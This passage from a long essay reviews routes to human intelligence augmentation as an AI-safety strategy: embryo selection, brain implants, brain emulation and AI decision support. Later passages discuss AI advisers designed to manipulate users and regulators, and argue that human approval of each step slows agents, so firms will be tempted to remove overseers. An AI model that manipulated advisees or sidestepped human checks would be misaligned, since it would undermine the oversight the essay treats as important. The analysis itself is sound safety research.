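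TsviBT dismisses nearly all such methods as "weaksauce", without giving data. Stimulation, for instance, might remove some obstacle to thinking well, but TsviBT doubts it would improve the days when people already think at their best. The meta-analyses support this view of drugs and stimulation but not of education, which could do a lot for a whole population, including the voters and officials who would have to regulate AI.

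### Algernon's law

Algernon's law may explain why the easy methods do so little. It holds that if evolution could have made some change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably would have had no effect on our ancestors' reproduction or would have reduced it. So if intelligence was useful to them, any simple way of increasing it probably has some hidden drawback. The law is named after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but only for a while.

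Stimulants fit the law well. They mostly raise the levels of chemicals the brain already makes, and evolution could easily have raised those levels permanently. It didn't, which suggests that higher levels would have made people worse at something else, such as sleeping or noticing things they weren't concentrating on.

But TsviBT lists several exceptions to the law. Food is no longer scarce, and people may care about more than having descendants, as Bostrom and Ord also argued. People also have resources that evolution lacked, including metal and electricity. Schools could also count as such a resource.

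The most important exception for genetics is that natural selection removes slightly harmful variants very slowly. New ones keep appearing, and a variant that lowers IQ by a fraction of a point hardly affects how many children a person has. Everyone therefore has many such variants, and choosing embryos or cells with fewer of them selects against them much more strongly than nature did. This exception covers only part of the gain, though. Some variants that raise IQ may be uncommon because they harm health or other traits, and selection using a score trained on IQ alone would favor those too.

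The exception is also more convincing for small changes than for large ones. Removing minor damage should produce a brain like those of the healthiest and cleverest people alive. The exception gives less reassurance about a change of 10 standard deviations, which would produce a kind of brain that has never evolved.

| Route | Demonstrated gain | Projected gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
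| Choosing the best of ten embryos | None yet measured in children | About 4.5 to 7 IQ points | Few embryos and limited accuracy within families |
| Repeated selection of cells or embryos | None | About 50 points (TsviBT), or 30 with the discounts above | Epigenetic marks, and scores far outside the observed range |
| Choosing whole chromosomes | None | About 19 points | Moving intact chromosomes between cells |
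| Editing stem cells or embryos | None | 30 points or more, with hundreds of edits | Making many safe edits, finding the right variants, epigenetic marks |
| Editing adult brains | None | 30 to 45 points as an optimistic ceiling | Delivery, DNA damage and a brain that has finished growing |
| Stimulant drugs | 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations on some tasks | Little more | Effects are small and wear off |
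| Brain stimulation | No reliable effect from one session | Unknown, probably small | No method with a clear benefit |
| Education | About 1 to 5 points per extra year | A few points for people with little schooling | Takes years, and researchers already have plenty |

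## What can brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation add to thinking?

Brain implants, like gene editing in adults, would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Most people who have the latest implants are severely paralysed, and the devices give them back some of their ability to speak, type or move a cursor. No trial has yet shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at solving hard problems.

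### How an implant reads and writes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can pick up. In 2023, surgeons at the University of California, Davis, placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the area of Casey Harrell's brain that controls the muscles of speech. Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns his attempts to talk into words. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which English speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out. Two other decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor movements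 and clicks.

The implant detects attempts to move muscles, and the researchers can train it by asking Harrell to try to say sentences they already know. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) stress that no such system can read arbitrary thoughts without much cooperation and training from the user. This limit may shift, since the American company Paradromics (2026) reports that its first participant's brain patterns differed between speech she attempted and speech she only imagined.

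Writing to the brain means passing a small current through an electrode so that nearby neurons fire. Doctors already do this to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. The same device can also read brain activity. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient who has used one implant both to stimulate the brain during recovery and to control a computer.

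Writing an idea into the brain is much harder than reading from it. A decoder only has to find some pattern that reliably accompanies a word. To insert the idea behind the word, engineers would have to know which neurons that person uses for it, then activate those and not their neighbours. Simpler kinds of writing may still be useful. In 2018, a team in North Carolina recorded epilepsy patients' brain activity while they successfully memorised pictures, then stimulated their brains with similar patterns. Their short-term recall improved by about a third. The result is promising, but these patients often have poor memories to begin with, and remembering a picture is very different from having a new idea.

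### Speech, typing and cursor control

Harrell used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as over 99 per cent. That figure comes from tests in which he repeated sentences from a screen, voicing them at only about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed them silently, at about 50 words per minute, accuracy was 96.5 per cent. In everyday use the system got 53 per cent of his sentences completely right, and he corrected another 13 per cent.

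Neuralink announced a faster result in October 2026. One participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the company has not said whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was repeating set sentences. The article also reports that a 2023 Stanford trial reached 62 words per minute, with nearly a quarter of them wrong.

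Another approach for people who can't move their hands is to decode the finger movements they attempt on an imaginary keyboard. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a trial by the BrainGate research group in which two people typed this way. The faster one typed 22 words per minute with few errors. An earlier BrainGate system, which decoded imagined handwriting, reached about 18 words per minute.

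| Trial or activity | People | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis, everyday use | 1 | 56 on average | Not measurable, since only the user knew what he meant |
| UC Davis, set sentences, voiced | 1 | 31 | Under 1% |
| UC Davis, set sentences, silent | 1 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, speech | 1 | 75 | 5.8% |
| University of California, San Francisco, speech | 1 | 78 | 25% |
| Stanford, speech | 1 | 62 | 23.8% |
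| BrainGate, finger typing | 2 | 22 for the faster | 1.6% |
| Ordinary typing | – | About 40 to 50 | – |
| Ordinary conversation | – | About 150 | – |

The fastest implants let people communicate at about half the speed of conversation. This is a huge improvement for Harrell, whose own speech is very hard to understand, but a healthy person can already talk faster. Some implants are faster than ordinary typing, but so is dictation, which a healthy person can use without brain surgery.

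Cursor control has come closer to normal. Researchers often measure it in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. On a grid of 36 squares, each correct selection is worth about 5.1 bits by the usual formula, so Harrell's 2.9 bits per second would mean one correct selection every 1.8 seconds. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts able-bodied people with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second and reports that a Neuralink participant passed 10 within a week. He can now use a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person, which is a remarkable medical result but not an enhancement.

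Synchron, another American company, avoids opening the skull. Its surgeons pass a mesh of electrodes up the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, where it picks up weaker signals through the vessel wall. Ten people received the first version, and one of them has used it for more than five years. On 12 November 2026 the company stopped enrolling patients for its second version because of a problem with the wire connecting the mesh to the implanted electronics, as 虎嗅网's *融资3.45亿美元后，最“微创”的脑机Synchron卡在引线上* (2026) reports. Synchron has also used OpenAI's models to suggest whole replies for users to choose from. This could greatly increase the number of words per minute, although the AI would supply most of them.

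China has approved an invasive implant for people with partial paralysis, and Chinese researchers have worked on both movement and speech. NEO, from Tsinghua University, rests eight electrodes on the membrane around the brain and lets people with spinal injuries open and close a powered glove. In 2025 a team in Shanghai decoded Mandarin from one patient at about 50 characters a minute, well below the speed of normal speech. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons and to exchange signals by ultrasound. That would remove much of the surgical risk, but the approach is at an earlier stage than the implants above.

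All of this evidence comes from very few people. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found 15 studies of implants that penetrate the cortex, covering 29 cases. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, notes that some groups of participants overlap and that long-term monitoring is incomplete. Neuralink's speech trial should add some safety data. It plans to enrol about six people, and its main measure is harm from the device or surgery over 12 months, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The company has put implants in more than 30 people, and in November American regulators allowed it to begin LINK, the larger kind of trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, adds that a successful trial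 would not guarantee approval. Even then, doctors would need much stronger evidence of safety before offering the surgery to healthy people.

### Would a faster connection help?

Plans to merge people with AI rest on what Pugnet calls "the bandwidth problem", that keyboards and screens are too slow for directing AI.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks such as typing, movement and memory, and found that people do nearly all of them at roughly 10 bits per second (summarised in Jiang, 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). Their work challenges the idea that the brain has much more to send. The bit rate counts only differences that change the outcome, such as which key a typist hits, but not how hard they hit it.

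Typing shows how this works. English carries about 1.3 bits per letter, because a reader can often guess the next one, and an average word has about 4.5 letters. *The transmission sense of information* (2008) uses these figures for a touch typist at 120 words per minute:

120/60 × 4.5 × 1.3 = 11.7 bits per second

By the same formula, conversation at 150 words per minute carries about 15 bits per second, Neuralink's speech result carries 7, and Harrell's everyday speech carries 5.5. Musk's estimate that people output less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day, fits these rates if people spend less than about two and a half hours a day expressing themselves at full speed. The megabit per second he hopes for would be 100,000 times the rate Zheng and Meister found, and it is unclear what a person would send at that rate.

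Similarly, people can attend to only a small fraction of the information their senses take in. *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) gives rough figures of ten million bits per second for what the senses send to the brain and about 50 for what attention and deliberate control can handle. This strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that screens already get information into the brain well enough. A person checking a 300-page plan written by an AI system would need about six hours to read it at an ordinary pace. Even if an implant delivered every page at once, they would still have to do all the work of understanding it.

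Jiang argues that the rate is low because people mostly choose goals and leave the details to well-practised systems. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, while the hands and spinal cord handle the grip, force and timing. A better implant could carry out each choice more reliably, but the person would still have to make it. An implant might also pick up words the user considered and rejected, so the user would have to confirm what they meant before the implant sent anything.

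These estimates all come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, and Jiang accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist. If it does, better implants should eventually reveal it. Cursor results so far show little sign of it. Neuralink's first user reached 9.51 bits per second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk predicting in 2024 that the company would beat the world record by orders of magnitude. In 2026, Tesla North reported a figure still only a little above 10. These results aren't conclusive, because users also have to see each target and react to it, which may limit their speed.

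Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertises more than 200 bits per second for the company's device. That figure measures how much information the hardware can carry, and it doesn't show that a person can express themselves 20 times faster than a typist.

The bandwidth argument also treats giving orders to AI and supervising it as the same task. Giving orders takes little information. A person can ask for a bridge design in one sentence, so a faster channel would save only a second or two. Supervision is limited by how quickly the person can judge whether the design is safe, and nothing in these trials suggests that an implant speeds up judgement. A fast connection could even make supervision worse if it encouraged people to approve things before thinking about them. I therefore think bandwidth is a weak reason to develop implants before AI, although there are very good medical reasons to develop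 them.

### Linking brain areas or brains

A more ambitious proposal is to use electrodes to connect parts of the brain that have few connections now. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT prefers this to connecting the brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write a program that transforms brain signals in a way that helps a person think. But neurons can learn to use new connections to other neurons.

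TsviBT's evidence is that long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. So much wiring is unlikely to have evolved if it did nothing useful. Metal wires or optical fibres could carry signals faster than nerve fibres and in less space.

Research on the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, only partly supports this. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat epilepsy, and patients' IQ scores usually change little. People born without it can also have a normal IQ, but they often struggle with complex, unfamiliar problems. Long-range connections may therefore matter more for difficult thinking than for IQ tests. Losing a natural connection is very different from gaining an artificial one, so neither finding shows how much adding connections would help.

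TsviBT guesses that a large effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, roughly the number of fibres in one optic nerve. Current implants have fewer than 10,000. Harrell's has 256 and Neuralink's has about a thousand, which would have to double ten times to reach a million. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, ten doublings would take 70 years. Modern chip manufacturing could make progress much faster, but each connection would also have to send signals into the brain, which is harder than recording.

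Electrodes also damage the brain. TsviBT writes that current ones kill more neurons than they record, but cites no measurement. If each connection killed ten neurons, a million connections would kill ten million, or less than 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the cortex. Even this small loss could matter, because it would be concentrated around the electrodes, in the areas the device was meant to improve. Bleeding and scarring could do further harm.

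Electrodes can also stop working. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of those in Neuralink's first patient were still working at one stage, and 39 per cent in the second. Paradromics (2026), however, reports more than four years of stable recordings from two sheep, which supports the durability of its electrodes but not the safety of using a thousand times as many.

Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections. They could perhaps share half-formed ideas that are hard to put into words, with less delay and effort than speech. TsviBT thinks this is worth trying but isn't sure it would make anyone much better at philosophy or alignment. Researchers can already talk to each other, and a direct link won't help much if the slow part is forming an idea rather than expressing it. TsviBT also suggests connecting a person to lab-grown brain tissue. Scientists have taught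 neurons in a dish to play Pong crudely, but nobody knows how to grow tissue that would help with reasoning.

### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would remove the limits that the speed and size of a biological brain put on thinking. In the race example, an emulated researcher who ran 100 times faster than a living one could take about ten weeks to get through the 20 years of ideas that have to come one after another. Developers could also run a thousand copies of their best researcher.

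To make an emulation, scientists would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. Finally, modellers would have to work out how each neuron and connection behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer.

The first complete connectome, published in 1986, was of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 500 million connections, after recording the activity of many of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that.

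A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. When researchers at Harvard and Google imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, the data took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes. Tracing the neurons may be harder still. Correcting the software's mistakes in the fly map took about 33 years of human labour, and at the same rate per neuron a human brain would take about 20 million years. Scientists would have to automate nearly all of that work, and AI is getting better at this kind of task.

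In 2024, a team led by Philip Shiu built a model of the fly brain from the FlyWire connectome, with the same simple rules for every neuron. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and most of its predictions held up in real flies. So a wiring map alone can explain some behaviour, but feeding is close to a reflex, and the model doesn't learn.

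TsviBT thinks emulation will have trouble with learning. Scientists have some understanding of what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on. An emulation without them might recognise a friend's face but be unable to remember their conversation. Finding out what was missing would also be very expensive, because the modellers could test the whole system only after building it.

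The computing power required depends on how much of this detail matters. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simple models of neurons were enough. It would take 10²² if each neuron needed detailed electrical modelling, and 10²⁵ if the model also had to include much of the neuron's chemistry. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so if simple models are enough, the main obstacles are scanning and understanding the brain. A single emulation that included the chemistry would need about ten million of those machines.

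### Human values in an emulation

Emulation, like human enhancement, is attractive for AI safety because nobody would have to specify human values. A faithful copy of a kind person would have the same memories, affections and conscience, even if nobody understood how the brain produces them. People who knew the original could talk to the copy and judge whether it was still the same person, whereas developers of ordinary AI have no original to compare their system with.

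All of this depends on the emulation accurately copying the parts of the brain that matter. TsviBT expects values to be especially vulnerable to copying errors, because they depend heavily on subcortical structures, whose cells are more varied and harder to model than those of the cortex. Modellers would fill gaps in the model by trying whatever seemed to work. They would quickly notice if the emulation couldn't speak, but a slight loss of compassion could go unnoticed in conversation for a long time.

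Even a perfect copy of a person's brain would live in strange circumstances. If it ran at 100 times normal speed, it would experience a century every year, and conversation with people would be unbearably slow. Its owners could delete it, alter it or copy whichever version worked hardest. I would trust a good person much less after a century of that, and they could also expand their own mind without the physical limit of a skull.

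Partial success at brain emulation might be more dangerous than any of this. It could give developers the neuromorphic AI that Bostrom warned about, which would have the brain's ability to learn but not human motives. TsviBT thinks it could be a major advance towards AGI. Genetic enhancement and linking brain areas carry less of this risk because they start with a normal human brain.

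## Does AI advice make people decide better?

Decision support doesn't require surgery or waiting for a new generation of children, and it is the only form of augmentation that many people already use. This makes it the easiest form to test, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on it. Their results depend heavily on which conditions they compared.

### Three comparisons

An experiment can compare people using AI with similar people working alone, with the AI working alone, or with whichever of those two does better. If the law or caution requires a person to make the decision, the advice only has to help people decide better than they would alone. But if advised people are supposed to replace autonomous agents, they have to do at least nearly as well as the AI alone.

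AI advice can help people decide better than they would alone but still worse than the AI would alone. Suppose a doctor judges 70 out of 100 X-rays correctly and an AI judges 85 correctly. With the AI's advice, the doctor corrects 5 of the AI's 15 mistakes but also overrules it on 12 X-rays where it was right. Together they judge 85 + 5 − 12 = 78 correctly, eight more than the doctor alone but seven fewer than the AI alone.

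More generally, let a be the AI's accuracy, c the chance that the person fixes one of its mistakes, and s the chance that the person spoils one of its right answers. Together they get a + c(1 − a) − sa, which is better than the AI alone only if

c/s > a/(1 − a)

To improve on the answers of an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, a person has to be more than 5.7 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The doctor in the example is only 2.4 times as likely. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, the person has to be more than 49 times as likely. So someone whose judgement stays the same can go from helping to doing harm because the AI has improved.

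### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

The losses came from tasks where the AI was better than people. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The researchers who ran it also had people classify bird photographs, again with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. This time people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are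 good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. The same three researchers now run a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents update automatically. By October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI by itself, so we can't tell from more than nine tenths of them whether the person contributed anything. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the pattern is the same as in the earlier analysis, which is reassuring because the two share almost no studies.

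The way people and AI share the work seems to matter. In over 95 per cent of the older experimental set-ups, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. *AutoAnalysis* finds better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested one such arrangement on a rating task where the AI was 87.7 per cent accurate and people 75.1 per cent. When people rated only the items on which the AI had low confidence, the combination beat the AI alone, because people were 71.3 per cent accurate on those items and the AI 60.5 per cent. But sending a tenth of the items to people would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. People also decide very little under this arrangement, and the AI's confidence determines which decisions they get.

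Feedback may help as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. But feedback may take years to arrive for the decisions that matter most here, such as when a minister relies on AI advice about whether a new system is safe to release or whether a rival will keep to a treaty.

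### Doctors with AI

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that AI advice helps. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI helped radiologists find suspicious areas and decided whether one or two of them should read each scan. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no more false alarms. Slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings with AI, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading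 to do.

The trial had no AI-only group, so it allows only the first comparison. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a different system on its own on 115,973 screening cases. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would also have recalled more women for further tests (6.5 per cent against 5.5). A fully automatic reader might therefore do as well as the Swedish radiologists did with AI, but the two studies can't show whether it would, because they used different systems on different women.

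AI advice has helped less with diagnosis from a written case. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors, half of them with access to OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, worked through six difficult cases. The typical score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that advice may have helped less here because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it. If so, a better model would not help these doctors much unless they also got better at recognising when it was right.

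One way to avoid this problem is to combine people's judgments with the AI's, so that nobody has to judge the advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses made separately by doctors and AI models. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes.

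### Forecasting

Forecasts are a good test because events eventually show who was right. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six questions about the future and a chatbot to consult. Those with an advanced model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group, whose weaker chatbot would not give forecasts. The researchers had told one version of the advanced model to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen, yet it helped nearly as much as the version with good instructions. People may therefore have gained more from discussing the questions with a well-informed chatbot than from the quality of its forecasting advice. But when the researchers left out one unusual question, the well-instructed version improved accuracy by 41 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the overconfident one.

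*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot study that made all three comparisons. Volunteers in Berkeley, California, forecast the answers to questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The error score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), multiplied by 100, so a person who always answered "50 per cent" would score 25.

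| Forecaster | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket's own odds | – | 3.5 |

The average error for all 42 AI users works out at about 13.6, only slightly better than people alone and far worse than the AI. The nine who argued with the AI did very well, but that is a very small group, and Ming sorted people into groups only after seeing how they had worked. Among AI users, skill at seeing other people's perspectives modestly predicted accuracy, while intelligence scores did not. But the nine successful users also scored higher on intelligence tests than the other AI users, so the results don't clearly support Dai's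 view that good judgement has little to do with IQ.

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people. By July 2026 several of them were statistically level with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rightly objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, but a tournament with new human forecasts had a similar result. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot in the 2026 tournament.

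Policymakers need forecasts that compare what would happen if they passed a law with what would happen if they didn't, but these contests mostly leave out such conditional questions. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists them among the things that researchers still have to test. Even an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) mentions a business where AI support made demand forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but also lowered total sales.

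Human forecasters who are no better than AI can still improve a combined forecast if they make different mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 beat groups of only people or only AI models. This advantage could disappear if everybody asks the same AI first. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites an experiment in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate, although Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign of a similar effect when they looked for one. Collecting people's forecasts before they see the AI's and then averaging the two is probably safer than letting people adjust their own forecasts afterwards, because the people in Ming's study who used AI to check an earlier guess did worst.

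### Bad advice and lost skill

People often accept AI advice when it is wrong. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a real product's would be, so hospitals should not expect losses on this scale. The experiment still shows that having an expert make the final decision is a weak safeguard.

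An AI that overlooks something can mislead people too. Ten British screening readers found 71 per cent of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when they used an AI that had missed them. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. In another trial, wrong advice from a chatbot worsened the reasoning of doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The problem is not limited to advice from machines. In a further experiment, the same bad advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

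Relying on AI may also weaken the skill people need to check it. Researchers in Poland studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4 per cent in the three months after it. The study had no comparison group, and differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall. Sánchez found no other direct study of lost skill.

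Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the example of a calculator, which gives the right answer without making anyone better at arithmetic. This seldom matters, because a calculator is almost never wrong. But if a government relied on AI for strategic analysis and then had reason to distrust the AI, it would need officials who could still do the analysis themselves.

### What happened in chess

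Chess shows how a partnership between people and computers can change as the computers improve. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at probing their programs' analysis and deciding which program to trust. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

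Chess programs have kept improving since that tournament, which people still cite as evidence that human-AI teams will stay ahead of AI. Players in correspondence chess may use any program and have days for each move, yet at the highest level nearly all of their games now end in draws. A person who overrules a leading program today is much more likely to spoil a good move than to find a better one. In the formula above, a has come so close to 1 that almost nobody can meet the condition. The human contribution to chess shrank from a decisive advantage to almost nothing in roughly two decades, while in forecasting the experts' clear lead over the bots shrank to a statistical tie in about a year.

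Chess is unusual in that everybody agrees on what winning means. Someone deciding on a law or a medical treatment also has to choose what to aim for, however accurate the AI is. A patient can let an AI estimate the odds of survival but still has to decide whether two more years of life are worth the side effects. But most work in an organisation is closer to estimating the odds, and employers will be tempted to drop people who no longer improve the estimates.

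### Tools for groups

Supporters of tools for better collective reasoning have so far produced more designs than results. Forethought has published proposals, and the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship paid people to build early versions of the tools. A working prototype doesn't show that a parliament or a company would make better decisions with it.

In 2024 a Google DeepMind team published an experiment in which several thousand people in Britain discussed divisive political questions in small groups. An AI system used the members' opinions to draft a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The study measured agreement, though, which doesn't show that what the groups agreed on was true.

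The results on fact-checking are mixed. In another 2024 experiment, more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But in a different team's experiment, ChatGPT's fact-checks of news headlines did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, even though ChatGPT identified most of the false ones. People also believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, much as the radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

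The social network X has tried a more promising division of labour for Community Notes. Since 2025, AI programs have been able to do the tedious research and draft notes, but a note appears only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Such a group should be harder to fool than one reader relying on one chatbot.

### Manipulation and collusion

An AI that can talk people out of conspiracy theories can probably also talk them into one. A 2025 study of about 77,000 people in Britain found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an AI adviser to nudge users towards the company's own interests. Users would find this hard to notice if the advice was excellent on everything except the few questions the company cared about, such as how strictly to regulate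 AI companies. The officials who oversee these companies would be an obvious target, and they may well be using the companies' models.

Tools for reaching agreement can also help people make harmful agreements. Software that helps two governments find a treaty they would both sign could help two companies fix prices or a group of officers plan a coup. Forecasting tools could add to the danger if only one side had them, because that side could use its better predictions to gain money or influence, which it could then use to get still better tools.

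Developers can reduce some of these risks by offering the same tool to all sides and letting outsiders test it for bias. Openness suits fact-checking, since anyone can look up the evidence behind a public note. Openness is harder in negotiation, because each side has to tell the software the least it would accept, and honest negotiators have as much need as conspirators to keep that secret.

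## Can tools that advise compete with agents that act?

Putting augmentation before autonomous AI only works if people don't turn their advisory tools into agents, and the conversion is technically easy. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who took comfort from the fact that programmers can leave out the step in which software carries out its own recommendation. But programmers can also put that step back, and Branwen argues that they usually will, because agents are faster, cheaper and better at learning.

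### Speed and cost

People usually ask for advice because they want a result. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and a trader who asks which shares to buy wants a profit. The person who has to act on the advice is also often the slowest part of the process. Branwen gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can at most double the speed of trading unless the firm removes the overseer.

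Suppose an AI system takes 10 seconds to do each step of a task and a person takes 60 seconds to check it. Each step then takes 70 seconds, and removing the check makes the task seven times faster. In general, if the system takes m seconds and the check takes r, removing the check multiplies the speed by (m + r)/m, which grows as the system gets faster.

| Arrangement | Time per step if the machine takes 10 seconds | Time per step if it takes 1 second |
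|---|---|---|
| A person approves every step | 70 seconds | 61 seconds |
| A person spends five minutes on each batch of 20 steps | 25 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Nobody approves anything | 10 seconds | 1 second |

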